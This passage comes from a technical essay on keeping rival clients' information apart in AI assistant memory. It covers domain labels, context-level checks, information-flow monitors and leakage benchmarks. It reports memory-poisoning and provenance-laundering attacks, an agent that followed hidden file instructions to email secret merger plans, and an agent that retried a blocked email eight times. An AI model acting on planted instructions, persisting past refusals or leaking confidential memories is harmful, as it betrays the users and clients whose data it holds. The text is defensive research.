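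The intersection follows from the audience rule, which admits a memory only if everyone present heard it originally. With s for the summary,

Aud(s) = Aud(A4) ∩ Aud(B3) = {consultant}

because only the consultant was on both calls. Nobody can learn from s anything that they had not already heard. In eight matched cases, summaries stored with an intersected audience were all still available to the people entitled to them, and blanket suppression left none available. For protecting viewers, the intersection is clearly the better choice.

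It doesn't protect the combination. When the consultant asks for next quarter's pricing note, the only person present is in Aud(s), so the audience rule admits the summary. A single record has now put Alder's plans and Birch's plans into the same context. Its domains are

d(s) = d(A4) ∪ d(B3) = {Alder, Birch}

which makes s a prohibited context all by itself. An audience shrinks with every source, because a reader must be entitled to all of them. A domain set grows with every source, because the duties attached to each one continue to apply. A system that tracks only audiences will treat s as safe for the consultant. So will a system that files s under "practice" because it concerns both clients.

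With both labels in place, a correct check would keep s out of every context for as long as Alder and Birch remain rivals. There is therefore little reason to store it, and it becomes dangerous if it ever loses a label. The consultant can't decide to release it, because the duty is owed to the two clients. The remaining options are to write a separate summary for each client or to write none.

The job must also separate the notes before it calls the model. Once the model has written the combined sentence, A4 and B3 have already been in the same context, and deleting the sentence doesn't undo that. The job should sort the notes by client and make one model call for each client. Sorting by audience is not enough. It would separate A4 from B3, which come from different calls, but the consultant told the assistant about A1 and B1 privately, so both have the same audience and would go into the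 same summary.

### How consolidation loses the record

Consolidation, the merging of many stored memories into fewer, often groups them by similarity. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM uses in its agent products. It collects short lessons from an agent's past tasks, groups similar ones, and has a language model merge each group. With one model, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. This method works well for lessons about using software. In the consultant's store, it would tend to group A1 with B1 because they are similar, which is also why search returns them together.

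An early version of the system also lost information in a way that is easy to reproduce. After each merge it rebuilt the record from a fixed list of fields, and it dropped any field that was not on the list. Two of the missing fields were the number of lessons behind each guideline and a tag that another team relied on. No error message appeared. The remedy was a rule that the counts on the merged guidelines must add up to the number of original lessons, with an automatic test that enforces the rule whenever someone changes the code. A domain field would have disappeared in the same way, and it can have the same kind of test. For every memory m and every source p that went into it,

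d(p) ⊆ d(m)

unless someone has explicitly released m from one of those domains.

If a memory's source is recorded only in its wording, the model can remove it when summarizing. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle, but in one the user said so and in the other the claim came from elsewhere, such as a third party's report. Seven models then consolidated the histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real memory systems such as Mem0. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some claims from other sources became plain facts about the user. The remaining combination kept none of the claims.

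On average, the models kept 26.0% of the claims that had not come from the user, and about two thirds of those lost their source. In a version where the models had to keep the claim, telling them to preserve the speaker and any endorsement cut the share that lost its source from 55.8% to 9.9%. That is still too many for instructions alone to be a safe way to keep "Alder told us" attached to a price.

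Storing the source in a separate field worked better. Zhan and colleagues had a model choose the message that supported each memory, while ordinary code looked up who had sent that message and stored the sender as a label. Unauthorised actions based on the memories fell from 16.9% to zero, and the task success rate hardly changed (39.7% without labels, 40.0% with them). The labels concerned what a memory entitles an agent to do, but the same method would work for recording which client it belongs to. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. Attacks through consolidated memories succeeded up to 100% of the time, but once the platform itself recorded each memory's origin, none of the unauthorised high-risk actions they attempted succeeded.

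Asking the model to name its own sources is less reliable. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 memories against the passages that the writing model had cited for them. In nearly 60% of the cases where the citations did not support a memory, a wider search of the earlier conversation found support that the model had not cited. If the uncited passage had come from Birch, a label built from the citations would have left Birch out.

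A knowledge graph can lose the record of where facts came from when it summarizes facts from different domains together. Liu's system shows its graph's summaries of people only to the graph's owner, which protects other people but not the consultant. A summary of the carton market could include both clients' plans, and the contracts restrict what the consultant, who owns the graph, may see. In a later version of Liu's system, different audiences can share the entry that identifies a person, but access to that entry doesn't give them access to any facts. The same approach suits clients. The graph can have one entry for cartons and attach each price as a separate fact with its own domain.

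### Tracing a memory back to its sources

A store that has to label derived memories correctly needs a list of what went into each one. MemLineage keeps it as a graph, in which an arrow runs to each new memory from every memory that was in the context when the agent wrote it. Each arrow has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the source influenced the result. Ouyang and Hou designed this against attackers who plant text in an agent's memory, so their labels are levels of trust, from 0 for the user's own statements to 3 for outside material such as web pages. A new memory takes the least trusted level among its strong sources:

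trust(m) = the highest trust(p) among sources p with w(p, m) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. If every step in a chain is strong, the label on the original source reaches the last memory, however many times the agent has rewritten the text. The software then refuses sensitive actions, such as payments, that rest on a memory with an untrusted source.

In one test, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. A store that only checked signatures marked the summary as trusted, because its signature was genuine and the outside document no longer appeared anywhere. The agent then sent an email it should not have sent. MemLineage had kept the link from the summary to the document, and it blocked the email. Across three kinds of scripted attack, the signature check stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three, without blocking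 any of four harmless tasks. The scripts fixed every step in advance, so these results show only that the mechanism works as designed. With a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex, the forbidden action went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

The weights are the weak point. Ouyang and Hou considered three ways to set them: count every memory in the context as a full source, have a second model score each memory's influence, or read the influence from the attention values inside the model. They simulated a second model whose scores start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewriting, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the label is kept through four rewritings and lost at the fifth. A memory without any strong source counts as trusted by default, so the fifth version is recorded as trusted.

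Something similar could easily happen to the consultant. "Alder will raise its carton prices by 6% in February" could become "February prices will be high", then "avoid buying in February", and then a line in a general checklist. Each version is further from the original wording, but the advice still depends entirely on Alder's plan.

Missing arrows cause the same problem. When Ouyang and Hou let the agent write a memory without declaring its source, the forbidden action went through. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded source, but it also refused one of the four harmless tasks, which involved a reminder the user had written directly. The automatic version has another gap, because it records only the results of the latest search as sources. If the assistant looks up Alder's deadlines, then Birch's, and then saves a plan for January, the plan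 would list only Birch's memories as sources, although Alder's are still in the context.

For client domains the safest version is also the simplest. Trust levels have an order, so a memory can carry just the worst one. Domains have no order, so it has to carry them all, and a threshold only creates ways to lose one. The software should therefore give each new memory the domain of the session together with the domains of everything in the context when the agent wrote it:

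d(m) = d(session) ∪ d(p₁) ∪ d(p₂) ∪ … for every memory pᵢ in the context

This rule labels too much. If the consultant remarks, while working on Alder's note, that pricing notes should now run to three pages, the software will mark the new preference as Alder's and withhold it from Birch's notes. After a year, much of the practice's own knowledge would be marked as belonging to one client or the other. The consultant can avoid most of the problem by recording such preferences in a session with no client's memories in the context. For the rest, the system needs a way to release a memory from a domain. The consultant should see the memory's text and its list of sources when deciding whether to release it, and the system should record the decision. The page limit is obviously safe to release. "February is a bad month to buy cartons" looks just as harmless, but its list of sources includes A1.

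## Checking the whole set when the context is assembled

With trusted domain labels, software can enforce the {Alder, Birch} restriction exactly if it checks the context that would result from adding each memory. Let L be the set of domains already in the context, and d(m) the domains recorded for a candidate memory m. The check has five steps.

1. Set L to the union of the domains of everything the model will receive anyway: the conversation so far, tool results, and the open project if there is one.
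2. Take the candidate memories in order of relevance.
3. For each candidate, work out L ∪ d(m). If that union contains a prohibited set, skip the candidate.
4. Otherwise, add the memory to the context and replace L with L ∪ d(m).
5. Stop when the context holds K memories or no candidates remain.

When the consultant asks for next quarter's pricing note outside any project, L starts empty. If A1 ranks highest, the software admits it and L becomes {Alder}. The software then skips B1, because adding it would make L {Alder, Birch}, which the policy doesn't allow. It can still admit P1, since the policy allows {Alder, practice}.

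This check allows exactly the contexts that the policy permits. If the context is permitted at the start, no step can make it prohibited. Every part of a permitted context is also permitted, so the check admits its memories one by one in any order. For the store with twelve memories, the check allows all 496 permitted contexts and none of the 3,600 prohibited ones, while a safe item check allows at most 256. The check improves on the item check because L lets later decisions depend on earlier ones, as the list of opened files does in Brewer and Nash's rule.

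If L already contains a prohibited set at step 1, perhaps because the consultant pasted emails from both clients into the conversation, leaving memories out cannot fix the context, so the software should not call the model. For rules that aren't about domains, the software also has to count the customer contracts to enforce the limit of five, and record whether the context already holds the ZIP code or the date of birth to enforce the rule for anonymous posts.

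### Choosing the best permitted set

The order in which the check processes candidates affects which ones it admits. Suppose the context has room for three memories, and the search gives these scores for the pricing note.

| Memory | Score | Plain top three | Check, highest score first | Best permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | |
| B1 | 0.85 | Yes | | Yes |
| B2 | 0.80 | Yes | | Yes |
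| A2 | 0.60 | | Yes | |
| P1 | 0.50 | | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 2.55 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

The three highest-scoring memories come from both clients. The check admits A1 first, which rules out both Birch memories, and then fills the other two places with A2 and P1. Starting from B1 would have given a higher total score. This method is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revises its choices. It can do much worse than in this example. If Alder had one memory scoring 0.90 and Birch had three scoring 0.89 each, the greedy check would take Alder's memory and miss a set with a total score of 2.67.

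The best set is easy to find under the consultant's policy because a permitted context contains at most one client's memories. The software can fill one context per client, using only that client's memories and the practice's, and keep the one with the highest total. With ten rival clients, this takes ten short passes over the same search results.

The general problem is harder. Suppose a firm has hundreds of clients, some pairs of which compete, and the store holds one memory for each client, all with a score of 1. The best context is then the largest group of clients in which no two compete. Finding it is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, and one that did would lead to polynomial-time methods for thousands of other hard problems.

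That matters little for recall, which normally chooses a few memories from a short list. There are 21,700 ways to choose up to 5 memories out of 20, and a computer can test them all in a fraction of a second. Smaller sets need to be included because the policy may not permit any set of five. Choosing exactly 5 out of 100 gives about 75 million sets, so at that size it makes sense to shorten the list first or to run the greedy method from several starting points.

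Some researchers already choose memories or passages as a set, but to get better answers. In *p-DCIM*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a chip to do this. Their formula adds up the relevance of the chosen passages, subtracts a penalty for each pair that repeats the same information, and adds a reward for each pair that answers different parts of the question. A large penalty on pairing A1 with B1 would make the chip less likely to choose both. But the chip searches partly at random and enforces its limits only through penalties, so it could still return the pair, and the software would have to run the exact check on the result. The reward would also work against the contracts, because A1 and B1 are an ideal complementary pair for a question about next quarter's prices.

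The set with the highest total isn't necessarily the right one for the consultant. Birch's set wins by 0.15 because the store happens to hold two good memories about Birch's prices. If the assistant saved one more Alder memory that scored 0.80, Alder's set would win with 2.30, and the same request would produce a note for a different client. The scores measure how closely each memory fits the request, which didn't name a client.

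### Joined labels

The running set L is a label, as in information-flow control, a branch of computer security. Each piece of data carries a label, and a result computed from several pieces gets a label that covers them all. Dorothy Denning formalized this in 1976 by arranging labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that covers both. That label is called their join, written ⊔. When labels are sets of domains, the join is the union.

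Researchers have applied the idea to agents. The planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) keeps one label for the conversation and updates it with each message:

new label = conversation's label ⊔ message's label

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) likewise keeps a "current label" that summarises the labels of all the data a computation has observed. Tracking labels more finely through a language model is an open problem. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), one can currently assume only that a model's output carries the union of the labels on its input.

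Information-flow systems mostly use the joined label to control what an agent does after reading something, such as sending an email. For the consultant that is too late, because the contracts forbid the combination itself. The check has to use the label that the context would have after the next read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) describes a monitor that works this way. One of the paper's test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single step. A monitor that checks only the label before the call would allow it, and the label would change only after the email was sent. The APPA monitor first combines the current label with the label the tool declares for its output, so it can block the call before the tool reads anything. It checks the actual result again before adding it to the context, because a tool may return something it did not declare.

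APPA's labels would not separate Alder from Birch, though. Each label holds a set of permitted readers and a level of trust, and combining two labels keeps only the readers they have in common. The consultant may read both clients' memories, so the combined label still admits the consultant, just as Liu's audience rule does. But APPA also keeps a log of what the agent has done, and a tool can require that a certain event has not happened. The tool that opens Birch's store could require that the agent has not opened Alder's, which would apply Brewer and Nash's rule to that one pair.

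### What the check has to remember

Much of what a model receives does not come from recall. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs more than separate permissions for each tool, and that its permissions must also limit its cumulative use of information, its derived outputs and the combinations it makes across tools. For memories, this means a domain has to stay in L as long as anything that came from it stays in the context.

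Earlier turns are the simplest case. If the consultant asks about Alder's margin and later requests a note for Birch in the same conversation, Alder's margin is still in the context. So is the assistant's first reply, which also needs a label, because a reply like "I would wait until March" names no client but may depend entirely on Alder's plans.

Tool results can bring in a domain that the memory system kept out. A search of the consultant's email might return a message from Birch during work on Alder's note. The software should label each result by its source, such as a client's mail folder, and check it before the model sees it. Some tools return unlabelled data, which APPA marks as unknown and lets through until a later check needs the label. If nothing can settle the label then, the check fails. To apply a rule about what may share a context, the software needs the label immediately,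 so it should keep an unlabelled result out of the context until it or the consultant has identified the result's domain.

Agents also run several searches at the same time. If the assistant looks up Alder's and Birch's deadlines in parallel, both checks may run while L is empty, and both may pass. The software has to add the results one at a time, updating L after each. It should also test the whole assembled context just before each call to the model. This would catch any route the developers forgot to check, as MemClaw's developers forgot direct fetches.

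When a conversation grows too long for the model to accept, many agents replace the older part with a summary written by the model, which developers call compaction. The summary comes from the old text, so L must stay the same. Software that recomputed L from the remaining text would lose Alder as soon as the summary stopped mentioning it. Only a new context that carries nothing over can start with L empty.

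Notes that the agent saves need the same treatment. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that labels each statement with the authority of its source, so that a claim on a web page cannot later be mistaken for the user's own decision. The store saves the agent's answers as statements derived from the context that produced them and gives them the lowest authority in that context. Only an explicit request from the user to keep something can raise an item's authority. Domain labels need to be inherited in the same way, so each saved note is labeled with all of L.

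How far back L should reach depends on whom the rule binds. In Brewer and Nash's rule, the history follows the analyst. The consultant already knows both clients' plans, so carrying the history from one session to the next would permanently block the assistant from one client's memories without protecting anyone. In a firm where different analysts serve rival clients, the history should follow each analyst in a log that outlasts the session. Neither a per-session history nor a lasting log stops a person from copying Alder's finished note into a conversation about Birch, where the software would treat it as the person's own words. Searching pasted text for clients' names would catch only the obvious cases.

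### Splitting the work and merging the results

The consultant's software might split the work to avoid a prohibited context. One call drafts a note from Alder's memories, another drafts one from Birch's, and a third combines the drafts. The first two contexts are permitted, but each draft carries the domain of the call that wrote it, so the third context has the domains {Alder} ∪ {Birch}. Tallam describes the same pattern with three agents, in which two retrieve data they are each allowed to see and the third combines the results. Asking the third call only to choose the better draft does not help, because it still has to read both.

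Splitting the work is safe if nothing reads both clients' outputs. Suppose the consultant wants a separate note for each client. A coordinating agent can start one worker for Alder and one for Birch, and each can save its note in that client's folder. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, an agent can receive another agent's result sealed, with its label attached, and must raise its own label to look inside. The coordinator could therefore see that both notes exist without having either client's figures in its context.

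Each worker has to start with a blank context. APPA lets an agent open a temporary branch to inspect risky material without contaminating its main conversation, but the branch begins with a copy of that conversation. If the main conversation contained Alder's plans, a branch opened to read Birch's plans would contain both.

Short replies can also leak information. APPA can limit a branch to returning one value from a fixed list, though Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a branch under an attacker's control could still return a false one. For the consultant, the risk is a true value. If a worker reads Birch's plans and answers "no" to the question "Will Birch raise its prices before April?", the coordinator learns almost everything in B1. A reply of "finished" or "failed" is enough to manage the work.

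### When joined labels block too much

Joined labels only become more restrictive, which security researchers call label creep. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session that holds a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). The join of the three is untrusted and secret. If every memory saved from the session takes that label, even the harmless preference becomes untrusted and secret, "rendering most memory unusable".

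Their remedy is to label each saved item separately. The system splits the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts possible memories, and works out which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label under which the memory remains valid, within a tolerated loss λ. The user's preference would keep its own label because only the user's sentence supports it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss a source, which labelling the whole session never does. The risk is greater if an attacker writes text that blurs where one source ends and another begins. They accept it because a separate part of their system restricts what the agent's tools can do.

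For the consultant, a missed source is a breach of contract, and restricting tools later would not undo it. A model also has to judge which segments support a memory, and Liu and Zhao's check of cited passages shows how often models leave sources out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing hard labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. That may suit privacy rules that tolerate a little leakage. Under a contract that permits none, someone would still have to decide whether to treat an output labeled "5% Alder" as containing Alder's information.

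It is safer to keep the other domain out of the call that writes the memory, so that a narrow label is correct. When a user asks SAFE-Mem to remember something, it extracts the statement from the user's own sentences, with no outside material in the model's input. On a benchmark of memory attacks, Li and colleagues found that it answered 83% to 86% of such requests with the saved content, depending on the model, while attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 6.2% of cases. A stricter defence called TMA-NM held attacks to between 0.5% and 2.7%, but it answered only 2% to 10% of the requests. Although the labels in that test concerned authority rather than clients, a separate call of this kind could save the consultant's remark about three-page pricing notes without a client's label, even during work on Alder's note, because the remark contains nothing from Alder.

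*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a related method by Siddiqui and colleagues. The method estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in its context. The new response can have a narrower label because the other messages were absent. This works for labeling a note, but it cannot fix a prohibited context, because the model had all the messages in its context when it wrote the first response.

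The layout of a system with several agents also affects how far labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied this in a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 artificial tasks, each with 20 interdependent tool calls, and divided the calls among five agents. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received this data, even just to pass it on, stayed marked as sensitive. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, since a policy might block those calls.

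With four sensitive calls per task, a star layout, where all messages go through a central agent, lost about 5 percentage points more usefulness than the ideal layout for the task. A ring lost about 3 points more, and a full mesh, where every agent can contact every other directly, did about as well as the ideal. Layouts with a larger share of the possible direct links lost less usefulness (the rank correlation between links and loss was −0.96). Adding agents also reduced the loss, but it creates more links to monitor. A full mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty.

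Gregory and colleagues also found that giving the sensitive calls to particular agents reduced the spread, which supports having one worker per client. They conclude that no layout removes the problem entirely and that systems will need ways to remove labels from data. Their simulation counted calls that might be blocked and had only two labels, so its figures can't predict how much recall the consultant would lose.

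A domain rule can also exclude useful memories by accident. If the first search in a conversation returns Alder's street address, the rule excludes every Birch memory for the rest of that conversation, even though nobody needed the address. The software can avoid this by determining which client the task concerns before it admits any memories, and by starting a new context for each task.

### Choosing, asking or refusing

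When a request retrieves memories from two domains that can't be combined, the software can choose one domain, ask the user, or refuse. Choosing works well when the open project or the request identifies the client. Otherwise the assistant is guessing and should label its choice. A label such as "This note uses Alder's figures" lets the consultant notice a wrong choice at once.

For the pricing note, the best response is to ask the consultant which client it is for. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of asking users to confirm an agent's actions. The requests interrupt legitimate work, people who see many of them approve them without thinking, and users may not know which files or recipients a policy covers. Those objections apply to requests for approval, such as "Allow this?", but "Is this note for Alder or Birch?" only requires the consultant to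 supply a fact. The question should not offer "both" as an answer, since only the clients could permit that. Ordinary code should write the question from the labels, because a language model that read the candidate memories to write it would already have A1 and B1 in the same context.

Some requests, such as "Compare Alder's price plan with Birch's", can only be refused, because no correct answer uses just one of the plans. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never clear a block of this kind. In their system, a condition requiring that an event has not yet happened can be cleared only by an explicit waiver from someone with authority, because all branches of a task share the same history. Here both clients would have to give the waiver. In APPA, a ruling covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so permission for one joint report would not cover a second.

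An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. In one test of a policy monitor described below, an agent tried eight times to send a forbidden email, and the monitor blocked every attempt. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) deals with this by revoking the whole session when a guard detects a violation. Revocation suits an agent that may be under attack. For the consultant, it would throw away legitimate work on Alder's note because of one stray search, so it is better to skip the memory and continue.

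Any of the three responses can reveal that the other domain exists. The consultant knows both clients, so asking "Alder or Birch?" reveals nothing new. In a larger firm, though, the fact that Birch is a client may be confidential. An analyst working for Alder could learn it from that question, or from a refusal that mentioned a conflict with Birch. The software should therefore apply the item check first and remove memories from every domain the user isn't allowed to know about. The set-level check can then find conflicts only between domains the user is allowed to know about.

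Error messages need similar care, since the agent usually passes them to a model. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) compares an agent's proposed output with the protected records that the agent has already met. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, so that a refusal does not describe what it protects. Someone who tries many phrasings can still learn something from which ones fail. An agent that receives no reason also has little to help it find a permitted alternative. A reasonable compromise is to write the full reason in an administrator's log and send the agent a message that names only the domain it may keep using.

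### Monitors that follow dependencies between agents

A single conversation needs only one running set, but when several agents exchange messages, the software also has to track what each step depended on. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called PCAS that records these dependencies as a graph. Each message or tool result is a point, with arrows leading to it from the events it depended on. Before an agent acts, PCAS gathers everything the proposed action depends on, including information that reached the agent through others, and applies the policy's rules to that set.

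The rules are in a language derived from Datalog, which expresses facts and logical consequences. Two rules are enough to follow dependencies of any length:

- y depends on x if an arrow leads from x to y.
- y depends on x if y depends on some z and an arrow leads from x to z.

If a worker reads Alder's prices and reports to a coordinator, which then briefs a third agent, the third agent's next action still depends on Alder's prices. PCAS counts an agent's earlier conversation as a source of its next action, so it does not rely on a model to decide what mattered.

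One policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested, called "toxic flow," is based on a prohibited pair. An agent may read both sensitive files and files from untrusted sources, but once its context depends on both, PCAS blocks any email to an outsider. In the test, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini read a file with hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written warning in its prompt, it sent them in all five trials. With the monitor, it never sent them, and it still completed a legitimate task in all five.

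That policy lets the two kinds of data enter the same context and only blocks what could happen next, which isn't enough to satisfy the contracts. PCAS could enforce them with an earlier rule that denies any search of Birch's store when the agent's context depends on an Alder memory, and vice versa. The rule would need separate stores or reliable paths, because the monitor has to identify which client a search concerns before the search returns results.

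PCAS's best-known result, a rise in "policy compliance" from 48% to 93%, comes from a different experiment. The researchers chose six customer-service tasks, three for an airline and three for a shop, each likely to make an agent break a particular rule. In one, a customer who booked a flight by accident keeps rephrasing the reason for cancelling, because the airline's policy doesn't cover accidental bookings. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each tried every task five times. The agents passed 43 of 90 trials with the policy written in their instructions, and 84 with PCAS enforcing the rules and no written policy.

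So the percentages are pass rates on six tasks picked for their difficulty. The six remaining failures were mistakes such as choosing the wrong payment method, and none broke a rule. On one task the monitored agents did worse, with GPT-5.2 passing two of five airline bookings, down from four. Five trials are too few to say why, and the monitored agents also lacked the written policy. PCAS added about 20% to the running time, mainly because agents retried after refusals. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor outside the model can enforce rules that a prompt can't, but it tested no rule about memories from different clients.

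A search of the preprint server arXiv found no 2026 experiment that gives a memory system explicit constraints on the whole set of recalled memories and counts how often prohibited combinations get through. One may exist elsewhere. Liu and Ding's design comes closest, but it still decides on each memory separately. Wang and colleagues tested 16 scenarios using pairs of requests that differed only in whether the context contained one particular memory, with 192 pairs for each model. These pairs can show the effect of one memory, but they can't isolate the combined effect of two because only one memory changes at a time.

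## What models do with memories from another domain once they are in the context

Checking the whole set before each call requires trusted labels, a written policy and care with every route into the context, and many assistants don't do it. Pulipaka and colleagues cite extracted system prompts suggesting that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of a conversation. The model then has to use the right ones and ignore the rest. Researchers have tested how well models do this, mostly with one user's memories, where the danger is misuse of the user's own information rather than leakage to another user or tenant.

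### Questions built to provoke leakage

PersistBench assigns a domain to every memory and every question. An answer leaks if a memory from a different domain influences it inappropriately and is irrelevant to answering well. In one common failure, the model applies the user's traits to someone else. For example, a user whose memories mention panic over school exams might ask why a friend keeps getting headaches, and the answer might blame the friend's exams. The worst pairing in the benchmark was education memories with health questions, which had a failure rate of 61% across all the models, by a cautious estimate.

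Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of memories, each with a question, and then variations on them. Three other models answered every version, and a judge model scored how badly the memories had intruded on the answers. The search focused mostly on the versions that caused the worst failures. They then tested the best candidates on three models not used in the search, which reduced 875 candidates to 251. Human review and a final trim left 200. Another model added unrelated memories, so each question comes with 4 to 16 memories, ten on average.

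The benchmark consists of questions that several models had already failed. On a sample of 72 questions, the screening with new models alone raised the failure rates of five tested models by about 15 percentage points on average. The benchmark can rank models and show which mistakes they make, but it can't estimate how often an assistant leaks memories across domains in ordinary conversation.

### Results for 18 models

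Each model answered each question three times. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a failure, and a model failed a question if any of its three answers failed. The median failure rate was 53%, or 28% when only one answer per question is counted. The table shows seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Leaked, one answer (%) | Leaked, at least one of three answers (%) | Failed to use a helpful memory (%) |
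|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 1.5 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 76.0 | 91.0 | 12.0 |

The last column comes from 100 further questions that a model can answer well only by using at least one memory. Pulipaka and colleagues added them because a model could avoid all leakage by ignoring its memories. GPT-4o seems to do this to some extent, since it leaked little but missed more than half of the helpful memories. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on few questions and missed almost no helpful memories, so a model can do well on both measures. Across the 18 models, the two failure rates had only a weak negative correlation (−0.38).

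To check whether the memories caused the failures, Pulipaka and colleagues took 50 questions and replaced their memories with ones from other samples. Failure rates fell from a range of 4.0% to 59.5% to a range of 2.0% to 20.0%. Rewording the questions or putting them at the end of a longer conversation had little effect, although some models missed helpful memories more often in the longer conversations. GPT-5.2's failure rate with helpful memories rose from 26% to 46% in a test of 50 questions.

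The judge is fairly strict. On 52 answers that a person also scored, it counted 25 failures and the person 20, with 17 in common. The rates also vary between runs. In a February 2026 rerun of Pulipaka and colleagues' questions for Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models, Llama 3.3 70B leaked on 25.0% of them, against 17.5% originally, and GPT-OSS-120B on 53.0%, against 59.5%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one leaks more than the other.

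Newer models still leak. Liu and Ding ran the same 200 questions with a different judge and every recalled memory in the context. Qwen3.7-Max leaked on 44.0% of them, Kimi-K2.6 on 37.0% and MiniMax-M3 on 9.5%. In Pulipaka and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked on 64% of a 50-question sample. Leakage still varies widely between models, so a builder who plans to rely on the model to prevent it should test the exact one in use.

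*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, found that memory systems retrieve memories even when none is relevant to the question. It also measured attention inside the models and found that they then give those memories too much attention.

### Messages to landlords and emergency rooms

In PersistBench the user reads the answer, but a leak does more harm when the assistant is writing to somebody else. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with ten invented people, each with about 147 facts from nine areas of life, such as money, health and legal trouble. With all of a person's facts in the context, the model had to write roughly 46 messages on that person's behalf to recipients such as a bank, a landlord or an employer.

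Each fact needs a separate label for each message, because a fact that is necessary in one may be inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labeled the facts in three roles: someone who guards privacy closely, someone who weighs the pros and cons of sharing, and someone who is relaxed about privacy. It answered ten times in each role, and the researchers kept a label only if all the answers agreed. On average, a message had about 7 facts to include and 84 to withhold. Facts without an agreed label didn't count toward the score.

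They used two measures. Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that a message includes, averaged over messages. Violation, for n answers to each task, is

violation@n = (facts revealed at least once where they should have stayed private) / (facts that should stay private in at least one task)

Eight models wrote five answers per task. Violations ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o also had the lowest completeness, 44.0%, compared with 57.6% for Qwen3 32B. GPT-5 had 25.1% violations and 56.6% completeness. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest completeness, 59.1%, and 44.4% violations.

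GPT-5's violations were only 0.1% after one task. They rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks with one answer each, and to 25.1% with five answers each. The measure can only go up, because a fact that the model reveals once stays revealed. If a model had a 1% chance of revealing a given fact in any one answer, and should have withheld it in 40 tasks with five answers each, the chance of at least one disclosure would be

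1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

assuming the answers are independent. The 25.1% is therefore not a rate per message. It is the share of a person's private facts that has reached somebody who shouldn't have them by the end of the test. Persistent memory makes that the more worrying number, since the same facts sit in the context of every message for as long as the store exists.

Some disclosures were blatant. A message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the sender's nursing licence had been suspended. Another included a divorce case number in a message to an employer's benefits office, and a third mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus to an emergency room. More often, the model chose the right subject but disclosed too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those the model should have withheld. A filter that admits financial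 memories for financial tasks would let through both the needed facts and the ones that should be withheld.

GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the memory store gained more facts that a message should not contain, while its completeness stayed the same. This result comes from only five profiles, but it suggests that the risk grows with the size of the store.

### Why a perfect score could still break the contracts

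The judges in CIMemories assess one fact in one message at a time. Labels can mark A1, Alder's price plan, and B1, Birch's plan, as each belonging in the pricing note, but they can't specify that the note may include either one but not both. If both facts were labeled necessary, a note that combined them would score full completeness with no violation.

PersistBench also wouldn't penalize the note that the two contracts forbid. It doesn't count a relevant memory as leakage, and both price plans are relevant to next quarter's prices. Of its 100 questions about helpful memories, 65 need more than two memories, so combining several facts counts as success. A model with perfect scores on both benchmarks could still write the forbidden note.

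The benchmarks are relevant to a related risk, however. If the consultant asks for a memo to Birch's board and Alder's margin is in the context by mistake, the model has to recognise that the margin doesn't belong in the memo. The results suggest that it often would, but not reliably.

### Instructions that outgrow their original task

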